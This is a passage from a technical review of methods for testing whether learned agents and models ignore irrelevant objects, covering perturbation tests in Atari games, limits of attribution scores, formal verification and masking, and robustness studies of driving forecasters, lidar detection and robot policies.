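The 59% is only 3.63 percentage points above the script's result, a comparison that matters because 59% alone could suggest partial success. With this many levels, random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava better than the script, so it survives to reach more coins. An invisible coin is a better control because the same agent, with the same skill at staying alive, plays in both conditions. The figures are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. ACE's developers reported its results, and the algorithm is proprietary, so the results are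 hard to check independently.

In one recorded level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. Levels like this are good for distinguishing the two explanations, because an agent that only runs right cannot pick up the coin by accident. A tester could create many such levels by placing the agent to the right of the coin.

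The two-ball version of Pong needs a similar control, because the paddle sometimes hits ball 2 by chance. To estimate how often, the tester can have the program simulate an extra ball that follows the same rules as ball 2 but is never drawn, and count how often the paddle would have hit it. If the agent hits the visible ball 2 more often than the undrawn one, ball 2 is probably affecting its movements. Ball 2 stays on the screen, so the picture remains familiar to the agent.

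Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun agent's policy with its value function. In 950 images from different stages of a level, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the average predicted return. The prediction was highest just before the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The value function had come to depend on the wall, while the policy was to keep moving right, so testing only one of them would have given the wrong answer about the other.

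In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was relying mostly on colour rather than shape. In a third game, the agent earned reward by opening chests with keys, and one corner of the screen showed the keys it had already collected. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures of keys. Trying to collect them was pointless, but they looked like objects that had been useful throughout training.

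### Effects that these tests can miss

A perturbation test covers only the positions that the tester tries. In Breakout, the tunnel's saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so tests with the tunnel in different places could have given different answers. An agent might likewise react to ball 2 only when the ball is close to the paddle. If a reaction occurs in one state out of a thousand, testing 1,000 randomly chosen states has a 37% chance of missing it. Testers can improve their chances of finding a reaction by focusing on states where one seems likely, such as when the two balls are about to arrive at different heights.

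As with hiding objects, changing one object at a time can miss effects that depend on several. Pong's ball flickers, so an agent might use ball 2 only in frames where ball 1 is missing. Moving ball 2 while ball 1 is visible would then have no effect on the agent's behavior. To find this, the tester has to hide ball 1 and move ball 2 in the same test. Five objects with 20 positions each have 3.2 million arrangements, before counting speeds and directions.

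Some effects take many steps to appear. An agent with memory might store the position of ball 2 and use it much later, so its action probabilities would be the same immediately after the change. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to such agents, because the agents can remember earlier changes. Even without memory, a small change in one action can lead to a lost point hundreds of steps later. Atrey and colleagues stopped their Amidar test after 1,000 steps, so it could not detect any later harm.

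If the games run for longer, the agent's different actions in the two versions lead it into different situations, and many later differences in its actions are correct responses to those situations. Counting them all would exaggerate its reliance on the object. The tester can avoid this by editing a recorded game, as for agents with memory, but giving ball 2 a different path throughout instead of erasing it. As long as ball 2 cannot affect anything else in the game, any difference in the agent's action probabilities between the two recordings comes from ball 2, even late in the game. The tester still needs live games to measure how much reward the agent would lose by choosing differently.

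## What mathematics rules out and what it can prove

Some weaknesses of attribution scores are mathematical, so better software cannot remove them. For some networks, however, one can prove mathematically that an object does not affect the agent's action.

### When a score is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of terms that each contain one feature, every feature gets the score its own term would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used tool for Shapley values, have both properties.

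Suppose a tester wants to use such a score to tell whether a small movement of the opponent's paddle would change a Pong network's output $f$. The paddle's height $e$ is 2, the baseline is 0, and nothing else affects $f$. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(2) - f(0)$, whichever method the tester uses.

| Network | Score for the opponent | Range of $f$ as $e$ goes from 1.5 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
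| $f = 1$ | 0 | No change |
| $f = \lvert e - 1 \rvert$ | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| $f = \min(e, 1)$ | 1 | No change |
| $f = e/2$ | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 |

A network that responds and one that doesn't can both score 0, and both can score 1. More generally, the proof shows that a network can combine any behaviour near the present frame with any score. Bending the function up or down somewhere between the frame and the baseline can make the difference between its values at those two points equal the chosen score, without changing the behaviour near the frame.

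The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the tester is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include the bent functions. Networks built from ReLUs satisfy the second assumption, because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues then consider every test that uses only the scores. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no response, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly reports one, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

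$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so the scores add nothing to it.

Training may never produce the least favourable models, and Bilodeau and colleagues checked this possibility in two ways. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, they proved that the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the effect with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. But the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and a single pixel may matter much less than a whole ball.

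Another reply is that the theorem covers only small movements near one frame, while the tester wants to know whether the policy ignores an object at every position. If a network never responds to the opponent, an exact integrated gradient for the opponent is 0. A non-zero score therefore shows that the network relies on the opponent somewhere between the baseline and the frame, as with $\min(e,1)$, which responds to the paddle at heights below 1. But a zero score, the evidence for a claim of ignoring, does not prove that the network ignores the opponent.

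The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as object masking, whose scores for $\max(b,e)$ add up to 0 instead of 2. These methods have their own faults, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that few come with any guarantee. They suggest running the model many times instead of using scores.

The number of runs this takes depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit that an object moves. If the output differs from its original value by $\varepsilon$ at one position, it must also differ throughout a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ long. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a range of 10 units, a random position has at least a 1% chance of landing in that stretch, so 300 random positions all miss it less than 5% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together.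 For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues, who have to assume a value for $L$, estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time.

### Shapley scores that rank the wrong object first

The next result concerns exact Shapley values, so it has nothing to do with approximation errors. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever the others do. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to some sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. (This is relevance to one output of a network, not to an agent's reward.)

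Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that each take the value 0 or 1. In Pong terms, let each ball be either low or high, and let the network's output be:

| | Ball 2 low | Ball 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Ball 1 low | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ball 1 high | 1 | 1 |

Both balls are high at the moment, so the output is 1. Fixing ball 1 guarantees that output and fixing ball 2 does not, so ball 1 is relevant to it and ball 2 is irrelevant. For the Shapley values, average over the two positions of any hidden ball. The output is then 0.75 with both hidden, 1 with only ball 1 visible, 1.25 with only ball 2 visible, and 1 with both visible:

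$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.75) + (1 - 1.25)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1.25 - 0.75) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25.$$

The relevant ball gets no credit because its two effects cancel, as they did for $f = |b - e|$, so all the credit goes to the irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any number of variables.

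For a test of reliance, the score of 0 for ball 1 is a worse error than the 0.25 for ball 2. The 0 is wrong on any reading, because it suggests that the network ignores ball 1, yet lowering that ball changes the output from 1 to 1.5. The 0.25 correctly indicates that the network uses ball 2, which it does whenever ball 1 is low. If it never did, the score would be 0. But a reader who took the 0.25 to describe this frame would be misled and look for the cause in the wrong place.

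The proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes the characteristic function $v(C)$ used in it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies in this function, which averages the model's output over the hidden features. Their later overview bases it on sufficient sets instead. In the simplest version, $v(C) = 1$ if fixing the features in $C$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, $v(C)$ is 1 for every set containing ball 1 and 0 for every other set, so ball 1 gets a score of 1 and ball 2 gets 0.

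Other researchers have replaced Shapley values with different ways of dividing the credit, but *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that these can also give unsatisfactory results. Any score built on sufficient sets requires proving that a set guarantees the prediction, which is much harder than computing an average. Checking only a sample of the model's behaviour takes less computation, but the guarantee then covers only that sample.

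The repaired score of 0 for ball 2 also applies to only one frame. It does not prove that the agent ignores ball 2 in general, because the agent responds to ball 2 once ball 1 drops.

### Objects that help by cancelling noise

Suppose that a game's camera shakes up and down. The ball's height on the screen is $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is its true height and $n$ is the camera's shift. A mountain in the background never moves in the game's world, so its displacement on the screen is $x_2 = n$. The agent needs $s$, and the right rule is

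$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + n) - n = s.$$

If the camera's shift is independent of the ball, the mountain alone carries no information about $s$. But the agent still needs the mountain to work out the ball's true height. A ball that appears at height 4 is really at 1 if the mountain has shifted by 3, and at 4 if the mountain hasn't moved.

Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common attribution methods do with one. With the ball at 4 and the mountain at 3, the gradient is +1 for the ball and −1 for the mountain. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give +4 and −3. In their more general version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, and the best linear rule gives the features weights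 in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

With $c = 0.9$, $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the only feature that carries the signal, so keeping only the top-scoring feature would select the mountain.

Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives it a high score looks accurate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the same behaviour in simulations with SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods. It also cautions that nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice.

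*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) concludes that these methods are unfit for most of what people use them for. It proposes as a minimum requirement that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Some methods meet this requirement in this example. The Pattern method, for instance, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output is $s$, and the covariance of $n$ with $s$ is 0, so the mountain gets a score of 0.

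That zero is correct as a measure of whether the mountain carries information about the ball, but wrong as a measure of whether the network's output depends on the mountain in the picture, because editing the mountain from 3 to 2 changes the output from 1 to 2. Readers often go further and infer that a network has learned a shortcut because it responds to an object, and the objection of Haufe and colleagues is therefore strongest against this inference. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that a model may respond to a watermark only to subtract its effect on the rest of the image, and that attribution alone cannot distinguish this from using the watermark as a cue. In its experiments, models trained with a balanced watermark did equally well on images where the watermark was tied to the answer and on images without a watermark.

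The shaking camera also shows that a perturbation test needs care. Shaking the camera shifts the ball and the mountain together and leaves the output unchanged, but editing only the mountain's pixels changes the output. The first experiment changes the game, while the second creates a picture in which the ball has a different true height and the best action may also be different. The mountain therefore does not meet the definition of an irrelevant object when the rest of the picture is held fixed, and an agent that ignored it would play worse.

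*cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the effect to $x_1$ depending on both $s$ and $n$. $s$ and $n$ are independent, but once the observer knows $x_1$, each determines the other. To correct this, the paper adds causal knowledge to the Shapley calculation, while *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tries to reduce such scores for more complicated models. A tester of a simulated game can get causal knowledge from the program, which already specifies what causes what.

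### Proving that the action cannot change

Formal verification uses logic or exact arithmetic to prove a statement about every input in a stated set. To verify that an object cannot affect an action, fix everything else in the state $x$ and let the object $o$ range over a set $O$. Let $a^*$ be the action the agent now prefers. Its margin is its score minus the best score of any other action:

$$m(o) = f_{a^*}(x,o) - \max_{a \ne a^*} f_a(x,o).$$

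If $m(o) > 0$ for every $o$ in $O$, an agent that always takes the top-rated action takes $a^*$ wherever the object is. In Marques-Silva and Huang's terms, everything except the object is a sufficient set for the action, at least within $O$.

Take a network whose margin depends on the opponent's height as

$$m = 1 - 0.2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(e).$$

For $e$ between 0 and 4, the ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 4. Multiplying by 0.2 gives a number between 0 and 0.8, so the margin lies between 0.2 and 1. Because the margin never reaches 0, this proves that the action is the same at every height in this range. For $e$ between 0 and 6, the margin can fall to −0.2, so the proof fails, and $e = 6$ is a counterexample that the tester can load into the game and watch.

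In the first range, the action stays the same while the margin varies by 0.8, so an attribution method could correctly give the opponent a large score. The proof is also not enough for an agent that picks actions at random according to their scores. Suppose the agent has two actions and its network converts the margin into a probability with the usual formula, $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. The preferred action then has a probability of 73% when the margin is 1 and 55% when it is 0.2. For such an agent, the tester must prove that the probabilities stay within a tolerance.

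Larger networks make the arithmetic harder. Suppose two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(e)$, and the margin is

$$m = 1 + 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(e) - 0.6 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(e).$$

For $e$ from 0 to 4, the true minimum is 0.6. A program that bounds each term separately allows the first to be 0 while the second is 2.4, which gives a minimum of −1.4. This bound is valid but too loose to prove anything useful. The program can find the exact minimum by splitting the problem into cases, with each ReLU fixed as on or off in each case. The network is then linear within each case, so the minimum there is easy to find.

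With $k$ undecided ReLUs, there can be $2^k$ cases. Twenty undecided ReLUs give about a million cases, and 512, the size of the last hidden layer in the agents of Beylier and colleagues, would give about $10^{154}$. Solvers try to rule out most cases without examining them, which is easier because moving a single object leaves many units unaffected. Marques-Silva and Huang still list the amount of computation required as a drawback of formal methods. If a solver runs out of time, it has neither proved nor disproved the property being tested.

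A proof can also use a limit $L$ on how fast the margin can change. In the first example, the margin changes by at most 0.2 for each unit of height. Running the network at heights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives margins of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Every other height is within half a unit of one of these, so its margin is at least $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Five runs and a known limit therefore prove that the margin is positive at every height. For a deep network, it is hard to find a limit that is both valid and small.

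Proofs about separate objects can miss a joint effect, just as hiding objects one at a time can. Suppose the ball is at $b$, the opponent is at $e$, and an agent goes up whenever $\max(b, e) \ge 2$. If both are at 2, we can prove that changing either one alone doesn't affect the action, but if both drop to 0, the agent no longer goes up. The proof about the opponent also holds only while the ball is at 2 or higher. If the ball is at 1, the action depends on where the opponent is.

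### From a row of numbers to a moving picture

In these examples, the object was a single number. This works well for agents that receive a list of positions, but most agents receive pixels, so the tester has to define which images count as "the same frame with the ball elsewhere".

Proofs about image classifiers often let every pixel vary by a small amount. That doesn't cover moving a white ball across a black screen, which changes some pixels as much as possible. The tester could instead let every pixel in a region take any value, but almost all the resulting pictures would be meaningless. A region of 20 by 20 pixels, each black or white, has $2^{400}$ possible patterns, and only 361 of them show a single ball of 2 by 2 pixels. The solver would probably find some pattern of static that changes the action, which would not show whether moving the ball can change it.

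For a simple game, listing the real positions is better. A 2-by-2 ball fits into an 84-by-84 frame in 6,889 places, and running the network on all of them is a proof for that state, without a solver. If the agent sees four frames, the test must cover every combination of position and velocity, which is about 55,000 runs with eight possible velocities. This works because the set is finite and the ball always looks the same. An object filmed by a camera changes its apparent size, casts shadows and covers other things. A proof would therefore have to include a mathematical model of how the scene becomes an image, and its conclusion would depend on how accurate that model is.

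A proof for one state covers only one decision. To prove a claim about whole episodes, the tester has to let the rest of the state, $x$, vary too, and show that no $x$, $o$ and $o'$ exist for which the action differs. In effect, the solver compares two copies of the network that share $x$. If the result holds for every state the agent can reach, and the object has no effect on the rest of the game, the claim about whole episodes follows by induction. Two episodes that differ only in ball 2 start with the same $x$, so the agent takes the same action in both. The next $x$ is therefore also the same, and this repeats at every step until the episodes end.

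The argument breaks at the first reachable state that the proof doesn't cover. Tolerances also add up. If moving the object may shift the action probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.001 at each step, the probability that two episodes contain different actions within 1,000 steps can be as high as

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

For agents with memory, the proof must also either show that the object doesn't change what the network stores or cover every step at which the stored information could matter.

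### Removing the object from the input

A guarantee is much easier to obtain if the network never receives the object, as when a program erases ball 2 from every frame. In general, let a program $M$ process each observation first. If

$$M(x, o) = M(x, o') \quad \text{for all } x, o, o',$$

then any policy that acts on $M$'s output alone ignores the object, however large the network is and however it was trained. Delfosse and colleagues' removal of Pong's opponent from a list of objects worked this way. All the difficulty moves from the network to $M$.

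OCCAM is a version for agents that see images. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, detect the objects in each frame, draw a box around each one, and black out every pixel outside the boxes. The "object masks" variant leaves the contents of the boxes visible, while "binary masks" replaces each box with a plain white block. The aim is to remove the background, so the guarantee covers scenery that the detector does not count as an object, but not a second ball, which the detector would box and pass to the agent like the first.

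Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper on the same idea, compared agents with and without masks. They trained three agents of each kind on the original games and tested them on changed ones:

| Change | Ordinary pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: different colours | 91 → 3 | 93 → 45 | 93 → 94 |
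| Breakout: red player | 153 → 8 | 218 → 18 | 214 → 229 |
| Freeway: black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| Boxing: switched positions | 91 → 57 | 93 → −6 | 93 → 41 |
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 15 → −10 | 17 → 9 | 19 → 7 |

*Average scores on the original game and on the changed one.*

The colour results follow from how the masks are built. Binary masks erase colour, so recolouring an object cannot affect the agent as long as the boxes stay the same, and the scores didn't fall. Object masks keep the colours inside the boxes, and agents that used them scored lower after recolouring. Neither mask guarantees that an agent will cope when the boxers switch positions, and in that test both kinds of masked agent did worse than agents that used ordinary pixels.

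The Pong result, by contrast, is an experimental finding about particular agents. The opponent stays visible in both kinds of mask, so masking doesn't prevent the agent from following it. The researchers suggest that masking and the network's focus on nearby pixels together make the ball easier to use. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because agents with object masks scored 8.6 against the stopping opponent in the shorter paper and 20 in the longer one.

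The guarantee also depends on the detector. These experiments took the objects from software built for Atari games, which gives consistent boxes. A detector that works from camera images might miss a black car or draw its box in a different place, and then the colour would affect the agent. If the detector is a neural network, the tester has to test or verify it as carefully as the policy. A detector that fails on one frame in a thousand would let the object reach the policy about once in a 1,000-step episode.

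A mask can leak in less obvious ways:

- OCCAM's object masks show everything inside a box. If ball 2 passes through the box around ball 1, part of ball 2 becomes visible.
- Painting an object black leaves a black hole on any other background, and the hole shows where the object is.
- Ball 2 could push the detector's box for ball 1 slightly to one side, so that the position of the second ball reaches the agent through the first.

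A direct check is to move the object and compare the masked frames pixel by pixel. This needs no agent or statistics, so it can cover far more frames than a test that involves playing the game.

Masking can also remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies along a river, and OCCAM's masks hide the banks. In the longer paper, agents with object masks scored 7,939 on the original game, and agents with ordinary pixels scored 7,849. When the researchers straightened the river, the masked agents' score fell to 2,904 and the others' to 6,689. The masked agents had apparently learned the river's course by playing, since they could not see it. The masks guaranteed that these agents would ignore the pixels of the banks, so they could not respond when the banks moved.

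## Evidence from driving systems and robots

Testers can reload a saved moment of Pong as often as they need, but they cannot repeat real traffic with one cyclist removed, so researchers who study driving systems edit recordings instead. Researchers who study robots change the scene and repeat the task. Most game agents learn from reward, whereas the driving software in these studies learned to predict movements or recognise obstacles, and the robot policies learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. This section therefore counts an object as irrelevant if removing it would not change the correct prediction or movement.

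### Deleting road users from recorded traffic

A motion forecaster is a network trained to predict where road users will go over the next few seconds. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) used recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars to test forecasters' predictions of where the recording car would go.

Five human labellers watched each 20-second recording and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. A road user counted as relevant if at least one labeller marked it. On average, 13% of road users were relevant. The researchers then deleted all the others and ran the forecasters again.

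Each forecaster proposes six paths. Its error $E$ is the average distance between the car's recorded path and the closest of the six. The researchers measured how much the error changed in each of $n$ scenes:

$$\text{change} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|E_i^{\text{after}} - E_i^{\text{before}}\big|.$$

The absolute value matters because deleting irrelevant road users often improved the forecast, as it did in 43% of scenes for a forecaster called MultiPath++. That forecaster's average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but the average absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across six trained forecasters, the absolute change ranged from 25% to 38%. These figures include both increases and decreases in error, so they do not mean that forecasts became 25% to 38% worse.

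The researchers also deleted all the relevant road users and, separately, a random selection of irrelevant ones equal in number to the relevant ones:

| Forecaster | All irrelevant deleted | Equal number of irrelevant deleted | All relevant deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 37.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 26.8% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | 25.7% | 10.6% | 31.1% |

*Average change per scene, as a share of the original error, for forecasters trained only on the recording car.*

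Deleting all the irrelevant road users had almost as large an effect as deleting all the relevant ones, but it removed far more road users and left unusually empty scenes. Deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones had a smaller effect, but it left more ordinary scenes, so it is better evidence that the forecasters rely on road users they should ignore.

The predictions changed little in most scenes, but in a few they changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the forecaster predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road. In another, it predicted that the car would slow down, although the deletions had made the road emptier. Some predictions broke the rules of the road map, which suggested to Roelofs and colleagues that the forecasters were using other vehicles to infer where a car can drive. The forecasters did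 not need to do this, because they also received a detailed map.

### Who counts as irrelevant on a road

The labellers often disagreed. Of the road users that counted as relevant, 24% were marked by only one of the five labellers. Roelofs and colleagues had told the labellers to include doubtful cases, because wrongly deleting a relevant road user would spoil the test. However, the researchers did not expect them to mark road users that could affect the recording car only through other road users. In a queue of five cars, a labeller would mark only the one directly in front of the recording car, although braking by the first car could eventually make the recording car brake too.

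Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, argue that this omission biases the test. They also object that labellers judged road users one at a time, while the test deleted them in groups. Several road users can matter together even if none matters alone, as with the two objects in the Pong network $f = \max(b,e)$. The test compares every forecast with the original recorded path, so it can count a correct response to a group deletion as an error.

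Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians, deleted one pedestrian at a time, and reran the simulation to measure exactly how each deletion changed the path of the person under study. They took the distance between the paths with and without a pedestrian as that pedestrian's true effect, and compared it with the change in each forecaster's prediction.

The six forecasters' average errors ranged from 0.024 to 0.049 for pedestrians with almost no true effect. Errors were 7 to 23 times larger for pedestrians with a direct effect, mainly because the forecasters underestimated these pedestrians' influence. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasters are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, which seems to contradict the result from recorded traffic.

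The tests may disagree largely because they removed different numbers of road users. In the simulation, the mistake for an irrelevant pedestrian was about 8% to 18% of the forecaster's ordinary error. In the recordings, deleting a limited number of irrelevant road users changed the error by 8% to 16%. The two studies used different measures and kinds of traffic, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that simulated and recorded traffic give opposite answers.

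A harder problem is that a road user can help predict what the recording car will do without influencing it. Suppose a car in the next lane slows down for a pedestrian whom the sensors cannot detect. That car doesn't cause the recording car to slow down, but its slowing is evidence that the recording car will too. A good forecaster should use that evidence, so responding to a road user labeled irrelevant is not always a fault.

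### Making forecasters ignore more

Roelofs and colleagues deleted stationary road users at random during training. One forecaster's change per scene fell from 25.1% to 22.3% of its ordinary error, and its forecasts became more accurate. In a separate experiment with another forecaster, they used the human labels to choose whom to delete, and the change fell less, from 38.0% to 37.0%. Training a forecaster on all of the recordings instead of a tenth of them also reduced the change, from 37.0% to 25.1%.

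Other researchers changed the training objective or the network. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a method that combines the relevant features of a scene with many samples of irrelevant ones, then penalises the forecaster if its predictions vary. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) adds a network that estimates which road users influence which others. The forecaster can draw information only through these links, and a penalty keeps their number small. The paper reports that this made forecasts up to 54% more robust, with little loss of accuracy.

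A car that this filter excludes can still affect the forecast. The network that selects the links first combines information from all the road users, so the excluded car can influence which others the filter keeps. To test for this, a researcher would have to delete the car from the scene before applying the filter.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer forecasters on the CausalAgents labels. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for one and 17.0% for the other, while deleting relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. The newer forecasters separated the two groups much better than the 2022 ones did, although the researchers trained them differently, on a fifth of the dataset.

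As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added a bottleneck, a part of the network that limits how much information about the surroundings reaches the forecast. It reduced the effect of irrelevant road users to 11.6% and 14.8%, but it also reduced the effect of relevant ones to 58.1% and 65.6%. The bottleneck therefore made the forecasters less sensitive to all road users, and Jost and colleagues acknowledge that it did not help the forecasters tell relevant road users from irrelevant ones.

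They also calculated a Shapley value for each road user's contribution to the accuracy of a forecast. The values were consistent about which road users were helpful within a single trained model, but across five copies trained with different random seeds, they disagreed about as much as random guesses would. Because these values measure contributions to accuracy, they can miss a forecast's reliance on a road user. If a road user shifts a forecast from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it, the error stays the same even though the forecast depends on that road user.

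### Laser points outside the road

A driving system has to detect an obstacle before it can forecast anything. In 2018, software-testing researchers examined Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The software uses a map to identify which points lie in the region of interest, meaning the road and its junctions. A neural network trained to recognise obstacles then searches those points for cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

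The researchers added a few random points outside the region of interest, like those that airborne dust or sensor noise might produce. If $O$ is the set of obstacles detected in the original cloud and $O'$ the set detected afterwards, the software should satisfy

$$O \subseteq O'.$$

The extra points must not make an obstacle disappear. This approach, called metamorphic testing, checks a relation between two outputs, so the tester does not need to know which obstacles were really there.

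The researchers tested 1,000 recorded clouds for each number of added points:

| Points added | Clouds in which the software detected fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

Each cloud normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition increased the total by less than 1%. In one case, ten extra points made a pedestrian disappear from the results. The researchers compared only the number of obstacles, so they would have missed any case where one obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested further training on altered data.

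Apollo was supposed to discard points outside the region of interest before they reached the network. If that filter had worked perfectly, the extra points could not have affected the result. The experiment tested the filter, the network and the step that draws boxes around obstacles as one unit, so it could not show which was at fault. Comparing the filter's output with and without the extra points would show whether the filter let them through.

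The experiment also left out the tracker, which follows obstacles from one moment to the next. With a tracker, the rest of the system might still receive the position of an obstacle that disappears from one cloud. The failure rates measure obstacle detection in single clouds and are weak evidence of how often a car would fail to brake.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they are prone to the same causal confusion as other policies trained by imitation.

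*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines policies that learn by imitation from large collections of robot data, which combine many smaller datasets. It attributes shortcuts to the limited variety within each dataset and the large differences between datasets.

Suppose one laboratory records only drawer tasks on a wooden table and another records only cup tasks on a white table. The colour of the table then identifies the task, and a policy can succeed in training without using the instruction. If someone asks it to pick up a cup from the wooden table, it may reach for a drawer instead. Recording both tasks on both tables would remove this correlation.

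*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests such policies by changing an existing set of simulated robot tasks called LIBERO in seven ways. It includes OpenVLA, an openly available policy, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with a different fine-tuning method. Both learned by imitation:

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
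| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

*Average success rates on the changed tasks.*

Only some of these changes test whether a policy ignores something irrelevant. Changing the background texture does, because the correct movement stays the same. Moving the robot's arm to a new starting position changes the correct movement, so a failure may mean only that the policy never learned to reach the object from there. Changing the layout can also change the correct movement, depending on which objects move. The total combines all of these changes, so the separate results are more useful for judging whether a policy ignores irrelevant objects. Background changes did the least harm to both policies.

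By October 2026, the best overall success rates on changed tasks were much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy, fine-tuned on demonstrations, that succeeded on 87.8% of the changed tasks and 98.2% of the original ones. With changed backgrounds, it succeeded 94.1% of the time, about four percentage points less than on the original tasks. Two competing policies did better with changed backgrounds but had lower success rates across all the changed tasks.

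*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) also shows why the total is a poor guide to whether a model ignores the background. It compares models trained with and without its new method on the same 1,506 changed tasks, with one attempt at each. The method made one model more robust overall and improved it on six of the seven kinds of change, but not on changes to the background.

A policy may depend on the background even if its success rate stays the same when the background changes. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks with either background, but five tasks succeed only with the old background and another five only with the new one. The success rate hides these ten changed outcomes, just as the average error hid changes in the traffic forecasts. A tester should therefore compare the outcome of each task with both backgrounds. Repeating each task without changing anything would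 show how many outcomes differ by chance.

### Editing what the robot sees

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) presents a remedy based on this kind of test, called BYOVLA, which works while the robot is operating, without changing the policy's weights. The method identifies the parts of the camera image that are irrelevant to the task, finds which of them the policy is sensitive to, and uses image-editing tools to alter those parts as little as possible. The policy then acts on the edited image.

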